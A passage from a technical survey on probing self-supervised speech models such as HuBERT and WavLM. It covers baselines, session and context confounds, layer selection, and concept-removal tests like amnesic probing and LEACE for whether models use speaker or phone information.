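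The choice between a linear probe and one with a hidden layer can change which model scores higher. In *S-JEPA* (2026), WavLM scores higher than S-JEPA with a linear phone probe, 86.1% to 82.8%, but S-JEPA ranks first with 88.0% when the probe has a hidden layer. Reporting results from both probes shows whether a conclusion depends on this choice. Tanibata and colleagues repeated their phone experiment without the hidden layer. HuBERT's best layers were the same, and the average score in layers 10 to 12 still rose from 0.56 to 0.72 between the two rounds of training.

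### Spectrogram and random-network baselines

A small probe can still score well because the property was easy to read before any learning took place. Running the same probe on a spectrogram shows what was already accessible in the input. Running it on a randomly initialised network shows what the architecture adds by mixing and expanding that input. One way to compare a trained layer's accuracy $A$ with a baseline $B$ is the share of the baseline's errors that disappear:

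$$\text{error reduction} = \frac{A - B}{1 - B}$$

If a probe scores 95% on a trained layer and 90% on the same layer of a random network, training has removed half the errors, but only a sixth if the random network's score is 94%.

Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, show that a probe score can be misleading without an untrained baseline. They studied a recurrent network trained to match pictures with spoken captions. When they probed single frames for phones, the trained network did little better than an untrained copy in any layer, but it was clearly better when they averaged its activations over each recording and predicted which phones occurred in it. From the first test alone, they would have concluded that training hardly affected phone information.

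Each layer needs its own untrained baseline, because probe accuracy can change with depth even without training. In the same study, phone accuracy rose with depth in untrained recurrent networks but stayed flat in an untrained transformer. Mohamed and colleagues found that speaker accuracy rose with depth even in untrained transformers.

A spectrogram baseline for phones should include neighbouring frames. Otherwise the comparison favours the transformer, whose vectors already include context. Random vectors are not a substitute for a random network, because they contain no information about the recording. Chowdhury and colleagues trained probes on random vectors and, as expected, got roughly chance accuracy.

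A third baseline, a model trained on non-speech audio, tests whether a result depends on learning from speech or only on learning from sound in general. In *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, Martin, Gauthier and colleagues compared HuBERT with a copy trained this way, an untrained copy with random weights, and a spectrogram. Their probes had to distinguish consonants such as "p" and "b". Both trained models were close to perfect in their middle layers, so that result didn't require training on speech. The random copy did better than chance but far worse than either. The speech model outperformed the non-speech model only after the researchers compressed the vectors, and that comparison is uneven because they kept 16 dimensions for the first and 8 for the second.

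An early checkpoint can serve as a rough substitute for a random network. In Tanibata and colleagues' models, the best layer scored about 0.74 for relative pitch after only 100 updates and 0.85 to 0.86 at the end of pre-training, so most of the final score can't be credited to long pre-training.

### Separating the voice from the recording session

Baselines don't help if the labels themselves are ambiguous. In the rough model of a frame's vector as a constant voice $s$ plus a changing sound $c_t$, the room and microphone add another constant, $r$:

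$$h_t = s + r + c_t$$

Averaging over time doesn't separate $s$ from $r$. If all of a speaker's clips come from one session, $s$ and $r$ always occur together, so a probe can learn either one.

*Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors* (Raj, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) found that networks trained to recognise speakers keep information about the recording session. Given the vector for a single recording, a probe identified the session out of more than 800 with about 45% accuracy. There were only 62 speakers, so a probe that knew the speaker and guessed among that speaker's sessions would have been right about 7% of the time. But the researchers had made three extra copies of every recording with added noise, music or speech. If they split these copies between the training and test data at random, almost every test clip had another version of itself in the training data, which would inflate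 the 45%.

Other studies confirm that such vectors contain some information about recording conditions. In *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?* (2025), probes performed well above the chance level of 16.7% at identifying which of six handsets had made a recording. In *Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-related Tasks* (2022), however, accuracy at identifying the type of acoustic scene stayed below 40%.

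Linear probes on frozen S-JEPA, HuBERT and WavLM models identified the audiobook chapter a clip came from with 59.5% to 93.2% accuracy, depending on the model. The same person often reads several chapters, so recognising the voice is not enough to identify the chapter. Chowdhury and colleagues could predict the channel type from every layer of their models, but their telephone speech came from a different corpus than the rest, so a probe could recognise the corpus instead of the channel.

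Heo, Nam and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Session Variability*, show how this can harm speaker verification. They kept the same-speaker pairs of a standard test and replaced the different-speaker pairs with ones from a single session.

| Network | EER, standard test | EER, different speakers in one session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conformer | 0.70% | 1.99% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.77% | 2.17% |
| RawNet3 | 1.11% | 3.32% |

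The error rate nearly triples for all three networks. The new pairs also come from a different corpus, which may account for part of the increase. But the session contributes too, since subtracting a separate score for session similarity lowers all three error rates, for example from 3.32% to 3.05%.

To control for this, an experimenter should assign each session entirely to the training, validation or test data, so each speaker needs at least three sessions. VoxCeleb's video labels make this possible, because clips from one video belong to one session. A random split of clips, such as the 80/10/10 split that Chung and colleagues used for their speaker test, can put clips from the same session in both the training and test data.

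The texts should differ as well. Speaker vectors also contain information about words, and an audiobook reader's clips share a story and its characters' names. A reader may still use the same microphone across sessions and texts. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that a change of microphone, channel, language or dataset can shift verification scores, so recordings from another device are a stronger test.

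### Separating a phone from its neighbours and its word

A phone probe can use neighbouring sounds as clues. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) reports that a frame from the middle of a phone also encodes features of the phones before and after it, particularly in later layers. In *A predictive learning model can simulate temporal dynamics and context effects*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured how far this effect extends in time in contrastive predictive coding. Linear classifiers could identify a phone from frames up to 180 ms before it began, and over a total span of 540 ms, although the average phone lasted 84 ms.

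Martin and colleagues built a control for this into their labels. In one test, the probe had to group the "p" in "speak" with the "p" in "peak", and separate both from the "b" in "beak". It could have done so partly by detecting the "s" in "speak". They therefore added a third class of sounds that also come between an "s" and a vowel, so the probe could no longer infer the right class from the "s" alone.

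For a probe with 40 phones, shuffling the labels is more practical. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, shuffles the real labels among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. The phone version would shuffle labels among frames with the same preceding and following phones. The neighbouring phones then predict the label as well as before, but the frame's own sound no longer matches it. If the probe scores 90% with the real labels and 35% with the shuffled ones, the neighbours alone can explain an accuracy of only 35%.

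Another option is to train the probe in one context and test it in another. Liu, Tang and colleagues did this with vowels, for example training on vowels between two sounds like "s" or "f" and testing on vowels next to an "n". The probes transferred only partly, and how well they transferred correlated with how well spectrogram probes did, at 0.97 across word positions and 0.60 across neighbouring sounds. Transfer therefore isn't evidence of learned, context-independent phones unless it exceeds the transfer of spectrogram probes. *Bigger is not Always Better* (2023) describes ABX tests that make similar comparisons within and across contexts and speakers, without training a probe.

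Frequent words cause a related problem, because a probe that recognises "the" can label its sounds without having learned them in general. Testing on words that don't occur in the training data avoids this. Martin and colleagues used a corpus of separately recorded words, which makes it easy to hold words out, but the corpus has only one speaker. Tanibata and colleagues tested on new speakers and left out the two sentences that every TIMIT speaker reads, though common words can still appear in both the training and test data. A thorough test needs both new speakers and new words.

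### Choosing the best layer without using the test data

When 12 layers are probed, the highest score probably overstates that layer's accuracy. If every layer had a true accuracy of 90% and the test set had 1,000 clips, each score would have a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. With independent errors, the best layer would appear about 1.5 points better than it is. In practice, all layers are tested on the same clips, which makes the effect smaller, but a lead of half a point could still be due to chance.

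An experimenter should choose the layer on validation data and use the test data once, to score that choice. If there is too little data for a fixed split, the experimenter can use nested cross-validation instead. Martin and colleagues used an inner loop to tune the probe and an outer loop to score it, and the inner loop could also be used to choose the layer.

The choice should also hold up when the probe is trained with a new random seed. In Voita and Titov's experiments, ELMo's first layer scored 97.48% to the second layer's 97.31% with one seed, but 97.38% to 97.48% with another. Repeating the probe measures only the variation from training the probe. Testing whether a pattern comes from the pre-training method requires several pre-trained models, and Tanibata and colleagues had one run of each. Having few speakers also makes results less certain, and the test by Shah and colleagues had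 only ten. Resampling whole speakers gives a more realistic margin of error than resampling frames, because frames from one person resemble each other.

### A procedure for checking a layer-wise claim

The steps below test whether information is easiest to read from a given layer, but they don't prove that the model uses it. The first claim to consider is that speaker identity is easiest to read from layer 3 of HuBERT Base.

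1. Divide each speaker's sessions between training, validation and test data, with different texts in each. If there is only one session per speaker, stop, because no probe can separate the voice from the room.
2. Train a linear probe on every layer with several seeds, and choose the layer on the validation sessions. If the winner changes with the seed, give up the claim about layer 3 and name a range of layers instead.
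3. Score the chosen layer on the test sessions and on unused clips from the training sessions. If most of the accuracy disappears in the new sessions, the probe was mainly recognising recording conditions.
4. Run the same probe on an averaged spectrogram and on layer 3 of a random network. If either matches the trained layer within the margin of error, don't credit the result to pre-training.
5. Compare the layers again with a larger probe and by description length. If layer 3 leads by only one measure, limit the claim to that measure.

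For the claim that phones are easiest to read in layer 9, the neighbours and words matter more than the room.

1. Reserve separate speakers and words for validation and testing. If accuracy on new words falls to the level of the spectrogram, the probe has probably memorised words.
2. Choose the layer on the validation data with several seeds. If layers 7 to 10 are within the margin of error, the data don't support singling out layer 9.
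3. Shuffle the labels among frames with the same neighbours and retrain the probe. If accuracy barely falls, it came from the context and not from the phone.
4. Compare the layer with a spectrogram that includes neighbouring frames, a random network and, if possible, a model trained on non-speech audio. If the non-speech model does equally well, the result doesn't show that the model learned anything specific to speech.
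5. Repeat the comparison with a larger probe. If another layer then wins, layer 9 may still be the easiest to read with a linear probe, but it is a doubtful choice for a system with a larger head.

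## Does a successful probe show that the model uses the information?

A probe can pass every control in the previous section and still find information that the model doesn't use in its predictions. Researchers have tested whether models use the information mostly with text models, by changing a property in the vectors and measuring the effect on the output. In speech models, they have removed speaker information with little loss of phone information, but they have rarely tested how the models' own predictions depend on either.

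### Two meanings of "use"

A pre-trained model uses speaker information if its own output depends on that information. During pre-training, HuBERT predicts the cluster label of each masked frame, so it uses speaker information if removing that information would make its predictions worse. A downstream system uses speaker information if the decisions of its head, or of the fine-tuned model, depend on it.

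A toy model shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose it represents each frame with two numbers, $h = (p, s)$. The number $p$ is 1 for a vowel and −1 for a fricative such as "s", and $s$ is 1 for Anna's voice and −1 for Ben's. The output layer computes

$$o = 1 \cdot p + 0 \cdot s$$

and predicts a vowel if $o$ is above zero. A speaker probe on $h$ is right 100% of the time. Yet setting $s$ to zero in every frame changes none of the model's outputs. If a developer now trains a speaker recognition head on $h$, the head will rely on $s$, and deleting $s$ will reduce it to guessing. The new system uses the speaker number, and the original model still doesn't.

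In a deep network, whether the model uses the information also depends on the layer. For example, the layers above layer 9 may not use a property in layer 9's vectors, even though layers 1 to 8 needed that property to compute those vectors.

### Models encode properties that their task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether real models keep information that is useless for their task. They trained text models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One training set contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally many pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both for the tense of new sentences. They repeated the experiment for whether subjects and objects were singular or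 plural.

The table shows probe accuracy for one of the four models, a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Ordinary word vectors: property varied in training | Ordinary word vectors: property constant | Random word vectors: property varied | Random word vectors: property constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
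| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

With ordinary word vectors, making the property useless lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.6 points in any of the 12 combinations of model and property. The control is imperfect because software chose the sentences. Its choices matched the probing benchmark's labels for only 88–89% of the sentences checked, so the property probably still varied a little in the "constant" data.

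The last two columns show where much of the information came from. The models normally start with word vectors that another model learned from a large amount of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell by about 20 points. A probe on the finished model therefore detects information from the earlier training as well as information the task required. Similarly, a speaker probe on a speech recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0 might find information that remains from pre-training.

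Even with random word vectors, the probes stayed above chance. To find out when this happens, the researchers built an artificial task with strings of the letters a, b and c. One string "follows" from another if both start with the same letter, which is always a or b. The letter c appears only later in the string, and the probe has to detect it. They placed c in four ways:

1. at random in half of the strings
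2. only in first strings that start with a
3. in any string that starts with a, which gives a partial clue to the answer
4. in both strings whenever the second follows from the first, which gives the answer away

The probe predicted c well above chance in all four cases, including the one where c was pure noise. Smaller representations contained less of this useless information, although they worked equally well for the main task. A speech model's vectors, with 768 or 1,024 numbers, may also have room for a lot of information that the training task doesn't need.

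### Removing a property and measuring the effect

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a direct test of use. They applied it to BERT, a text model that predicts words from their context:

1. Train a linear probe for the property and find the directions that it relies on.
2. Delete those directions from every vector. For a direction $w$ of length 1, this means

$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\, w$$

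3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors and delete its directions too. Repeat until a probe does no better than always naming the most common label. This procedure is iterative nullspace projection (INLP).
4. Pass the edited vectors to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.
5. Delete the same number of random directions from the original vectors and compare the damage. Only damage beyond that of the random deletion counts as evidence of use.

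Before any deletion, BERT's output layer recovered 94% of the words from its final vectors. (In this version of the test, the words were visible in the input.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, property deleted | Word accuracy, random directions deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
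| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe can detect the start of a phrase in BERT's representations with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information does not harm BERT's word prediction. They suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties they tested, they found no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance for word prediction.

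Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, and the procedure deleted very different numbers of directions for each. For grammatical relations, it deleted 738 of BERT's 768 directions, which would ruin almost any prediction. The phrase results are more convincing because they don't depend on comparing properties. They are two clear cases of information that a probe can easily read but the output layer does not need.

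### How removal can mislead

*Amnesic Probing* uses a probe to select the information to delete, so errors in the probe lead to wrong conclusions about what information the model uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on the wrong features even when the right ones would give it perfect accuracy.

In the toy model, suppose that the value of $s$ is close to zero in some noisy frames, and that in those frames Anna happens to say only vowels and Ben only fricatives. A probe that seeks the widest possible margin between the speakers will then give some weight to $p$ as well, because it helps with exactly the hardest frames. If the probe's direction is $(0.6,\, 0.8)$, deleting it changes the phone number to

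$$p' = p - 0.6\,(0.6p + 0.8s) = 0.64p - 0.48s$$

For a vowel by Anna ($p = s = 1$), the output falls from 1 to 0.16. A little noise can then push it below zero and cause an error. The experimenter would conclude that the model used the speaker number, although that number has zero weight in the output.

The random deletions would not reveal the mistake, since random directions in a large vector rarely have much effect on the number that encodes the phone. As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. If performance recovered, they took this as a sign that the missing property could account for the damage. This check would also miss the mistake in the toy model, because an output layer that is given $s$ again can compute $p$ exactly, as $(p' + 0.48s)/0.64$.

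Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem by testing classifiers that had no reason to use the property. For example, they trained a classifier to detect contradictions on examples that either all contained a negation word or all lacked one. Then they used INLP to remove negation from its vectors. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's data, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance.

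Later methods choose the directions without a probe. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average vector. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal, and they derived the smallest change that does so:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $W$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ keeps only the directions in which the class averages differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With 18 parts of speech, this method, also called LEACE, deletes 17 dimensions from BERT's vectors, while INLP deletes 360 and still leaves some of the information readable.

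Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the original experiment with both methods. The table shows word accuracy, which was again 94% before deletion.

| Property | INLP: property deleted | INLP: random directions | LEACE: property deleted | LEACE: random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
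| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so those results don't show whether the model uses them. With LEACE, all three properties matter, but the loss for grammatical relations is about 7 points, compared with 87 in the original study. Kumar and colleagues' criticism weakens the test's early numbers more than its basic idea.

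The choice of deletion method also changes which layer seems important. Belrose and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, even though linear probes predicted parts of speech most accurately from layers earlier than 11.

LEACE can't separate properties that occur together. Suppose that $p$ and $s$ in the toy model agree in 80% of frames, because Anna's recordings contain more vowels. Their correlation is then 0.6, and LEACE replaces $(p, s)$ with

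$$(p - 0.6s,\; 0)$$

The output again changes, though the model never used $s$. A probe can also still identify the speaker among vowels alone, where the first number is 0.4 for Anna and 1.6 for Ben. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) draws this distinction between a guarantee over all the data and one within each class of the task. It also describes SPLINCE, a newer method that deletes a property while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task's labels.

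Correlation between properties matters less for speakers and phones than for many other pairs, since everyone uses much the same sounds in a long enough recording. It matters more for voice and microphone, or for pitch and emotion.

### Removing the speaker from speech vectors

In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) studied three recurrent models that learn by predicting upcoming frames. Two use contrastive predictive coding (CPC), and the third uses autoregressive predictive coding (APC), which predicts the next frames of a spectrogram directly.

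They averaged the vectors for each of 40 speakers and found the directions in which these averages differ most, then did the same for 39 phones. In the larger CPC model, the absolute cosine between each of the top 20 speaker directions and the closest phone direction averaged only 0.13, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. They then deleted all 40 speaker directions.

| Model | Speaker probe error | Phone probe error | ABX error across speakers |
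| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPC, large | 0.5% → 82.3% | 25.2% → 25.4% | 4.11% → 3.77% |
| CPC, small | 10.2% → 84.7% | 36.5% → 37.2% | 8.10% → 6.73% |
| APC | 15.5% → 85.5% | 36.3% → 36.8% | 9.83% → 9.24% |

The ABX test compares distances between vectors directly. In this version, A and B come from one speaker and X from another, so differences between voices can hide the differences between sounds. Deleting the speaker directions reduced that interference in all three models. The phone probe had little to gain, because a trained classifier can already ignore directions that don't help.

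The probe still did much better than chance, which would give an error of 97.5% with 40 speakers, so some speaker information survived the deletion. The deletion removed less speaker information from new voices. When Liu and colleagues found the directions with 251 other speakers, the speaker probe's error on the large CPC model rose only to 65.5%, though the ABX error still fell to 3.80%.

The experiment shows that phones remain readable after most of the speaker information is removed. But Liu and colleagues edited the finished vectors and did not measure whether the models' predictions of upcoming frames got worse. A model could still use speaker information in its earlier layers and output it in separate directions from phone information.

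Mohamed and colleagues found the same separation in HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, WavLM and data2vec. Within each model, layers with more nearly perpendicular directions tended to have higher probe accuracy for phones (rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.78). However, separation alone is not evidence of learning, because an untrained HuBERT also has a fair amount of it in its last layers.

Deleting phone information is more complicated. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* proposes that the previous, current and next phones each have their own set of directions in a frame's vector. If so, deleting only the current phone from each frame leaves copies of it in the neighbouring frames, and later layers could recover it from there.

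### Speaker information in silence

The amount of speaker information also varies within a recording. In *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech*, Feng, Hsu and Lee (2022) divided HuBERT's vectors for each VoxCeleb recording into ten equal parts and let a speaker identification head learn how much weight to give each part. The last part, which tends to contain the most silence, always contributed most. When they shuffled the parts of the audio before HuBERT processed it, the part that had originally been last still contributed most, so its position was not the reason.

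They then added silence a tenth as long as the recording and trained a separate head on the silent part and on each of the ten spoken parts. With the silence at the front, the head for the silent part identified 49.9% of speakers, while the heads for the spoken parts identified 33.7–41.6%. With the silence at the end, the head for the silent part identified 53.6%, and those for the spoken parts at most 43.3%.

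The added silence contains no voice, so its speaker information must have come from the rest of the recording through self-attention. Adding silence at the front also made the spoken parts less informative about the speaker. For example, accuracy for the first part fell from 41.8% to 33.7%. HuBERT seems to gather speaker information in the silent positions and keep less of it elsewhere.

The finding has a small practical use. Adding the same amount of silence at the front raised speaker identification accuracy from 80.7% to 82.4% for HuBERT Base and from 73.9% to 74.8% for wav2vec 2.0, but hardly changed it for HuBERT Large.

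All of this evidence comes from trained speaker heads, so it shows where a head can find speaker information but little about whether HuBERT uses that information to predict hidden frames. The silent positions may simply have spare capacity for it because they have no sounds to represent. One could test whether the model uses it by overwriting the vectors at silent positions in a middle layer and checking whether HuBERT's predictions for the spoken frames get worse.

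### Interventions on speech models since 2025

Most recent interventions change a speech model's vectors and measure the effect on another system, such as the voice converter in *Eta-WavLM*. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) uses a linear method to remove phone information from layer 9 of HuBERT Base, then runs a word discovery algorithm on what remains. Both word segmentation and the grouping of similar words improved, which suggests that phone detail had obscured information about whole words.

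Janse van Rensburg and colleagues changed properties instead of deleting them. They shifted WavLM Large's layer 6 vectors along the direction in which recordings vary most, then turned the result back into sound with a separately trained synthesiser. This moved the average pitch between 100 and 300 Hz and changed loudness by only about 5 dB. Shifting the vectors along a second direction moved loudness between 40 and 70 dB. But jitter and shimmer, the small irregularities of a voice, did not change systematically when the vectors were shifted along the directions that correlated best with them. Even a direction that predicts a property well may therefore fail to control it. When a shift does change the sound as expected, it shows that the synthesiser uses that direction, but doesn't show whether WavLM's later layers use it.

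In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to HuBERT Base and Whisper small. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a combination of a few active features from a large set, here about 50 out of 6,144. To remove the spoken letter "A" almost completely, they had to delete 1,152 features, or 19%. Classifiers could still recognise the other vowels until more than 27% of the features were gone. Information about a single vowel is therefore spread over many features, and a small deletion that has no effect may have missed most of them.

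In their second experiment, Aparin and colleagues measured Whisper's own output. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain only noise or music. They found the 100 features that best predicted these false detections and shifted them in the opposite direction. The rate of false detections fell from 0.37 to 0.11, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. A shift three times as strong raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

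This is evidence that Whisper's decisions depend on those features. But the researchers chose the features because they predicted the decision, so the result doesn't show that Whisper uses an independently defined property, such as the speaker's identity. They mainly compared their method with a simpler way of shifting the vectors, which reduced false detections less. Shifting 100 random features would be a useful further control.

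In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) used LEACE to delete information from nine layers at once in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, two language models that take in speech. He then measured how accurately the models recognised the topic of a news item or the emotion in a line of dialogue.

| Deleted | Dimensions | Ultravox: topic | Ultravox: emotion | Qwen2-Audio: topic | Qwen2-Audio: emotion |
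| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 82.9% | 40.8% | 80.6% | 43.5% |
| Pitch and energy | 2 | 70.0% | 37.7% | 75.1% | 25.5% |
| Random directions | 159 | 78.9% | 18.9% | 74.0% | 19.1% |
| Text | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Probes could still recover energy well from the last layer of both models, and pitch moderately well. Removing energy and pitch lowered Ultravox's emotion score by only three points, and Billa concludes that the models contain this information but largely don't use it.

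The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Deleting pitch and energy lowered Ultravox's accuracy on the topic test by 13 points, although the words alone should be enough for that task. Billa suggests that the test's synthetic voices may have inflated the effect. In Qwen2-Audio, the deletion also damaged information about the text. The random control had 159 dimensions rather than two, so it doesn't show how much damage deleting any two dimensions would do.

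The text result has a different problem. Both models also scored about 0% on a sentiment test with two possible answers, where guessing would give roughly 50%, so they must have stopped giving valid answers. Billa kept deleting the text directions while the models wrote their replies, which may have removed their ability to produce words as well as their knowledge of what the speaker said.

### What a successful downstream head adds

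A head that recognises speakers well from a frozen model shows that a new system can use the speaker information. It is no better evidence than a probe that the original model used that information. In the toy model, the speaker head succeeds completely even though the phone output gives $s$ a weight of zero.

Someone building a speaker recogniser needs speaker information that a head can use on new recordings. Whether HuBERT needed that information for pre-training hardly matters for this purpose. Ravichander and colleagues likewise regard probing as useful for finding out what information a representation makes available to later systems, however it got there.

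Whether a model uses the information matters to anyone who wants to explain the model or change its behaviour. To test whether HuBERT uses speaker identity, an experimenter could delete the speaker directions from one layer, run the later layers, and measure how well the model predicts the cluster labels of masked frames. As a control, the experimenter could delete the same number of random directions that account for a similar share of the variation. Deleting phone directions in the same way would show whether speaker or phone information matters more at each layer.

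Activation patching would give a second test that does not require choosing directions. *Beyond Transcription* describes it as swapping or deleting hidden states and observing the output. One could record the same sentence from two speakers, align the recordings in time, and copy the vectors of one into the other at a chosen layer. If this changed the predictions more than swapping two recordings by the same speaker did, that would be evidence that the voice caused the difference. None of the speech experiments above measured how removing speaker identity or phones changes the pre-training predictions of HuBERT or WavLM.
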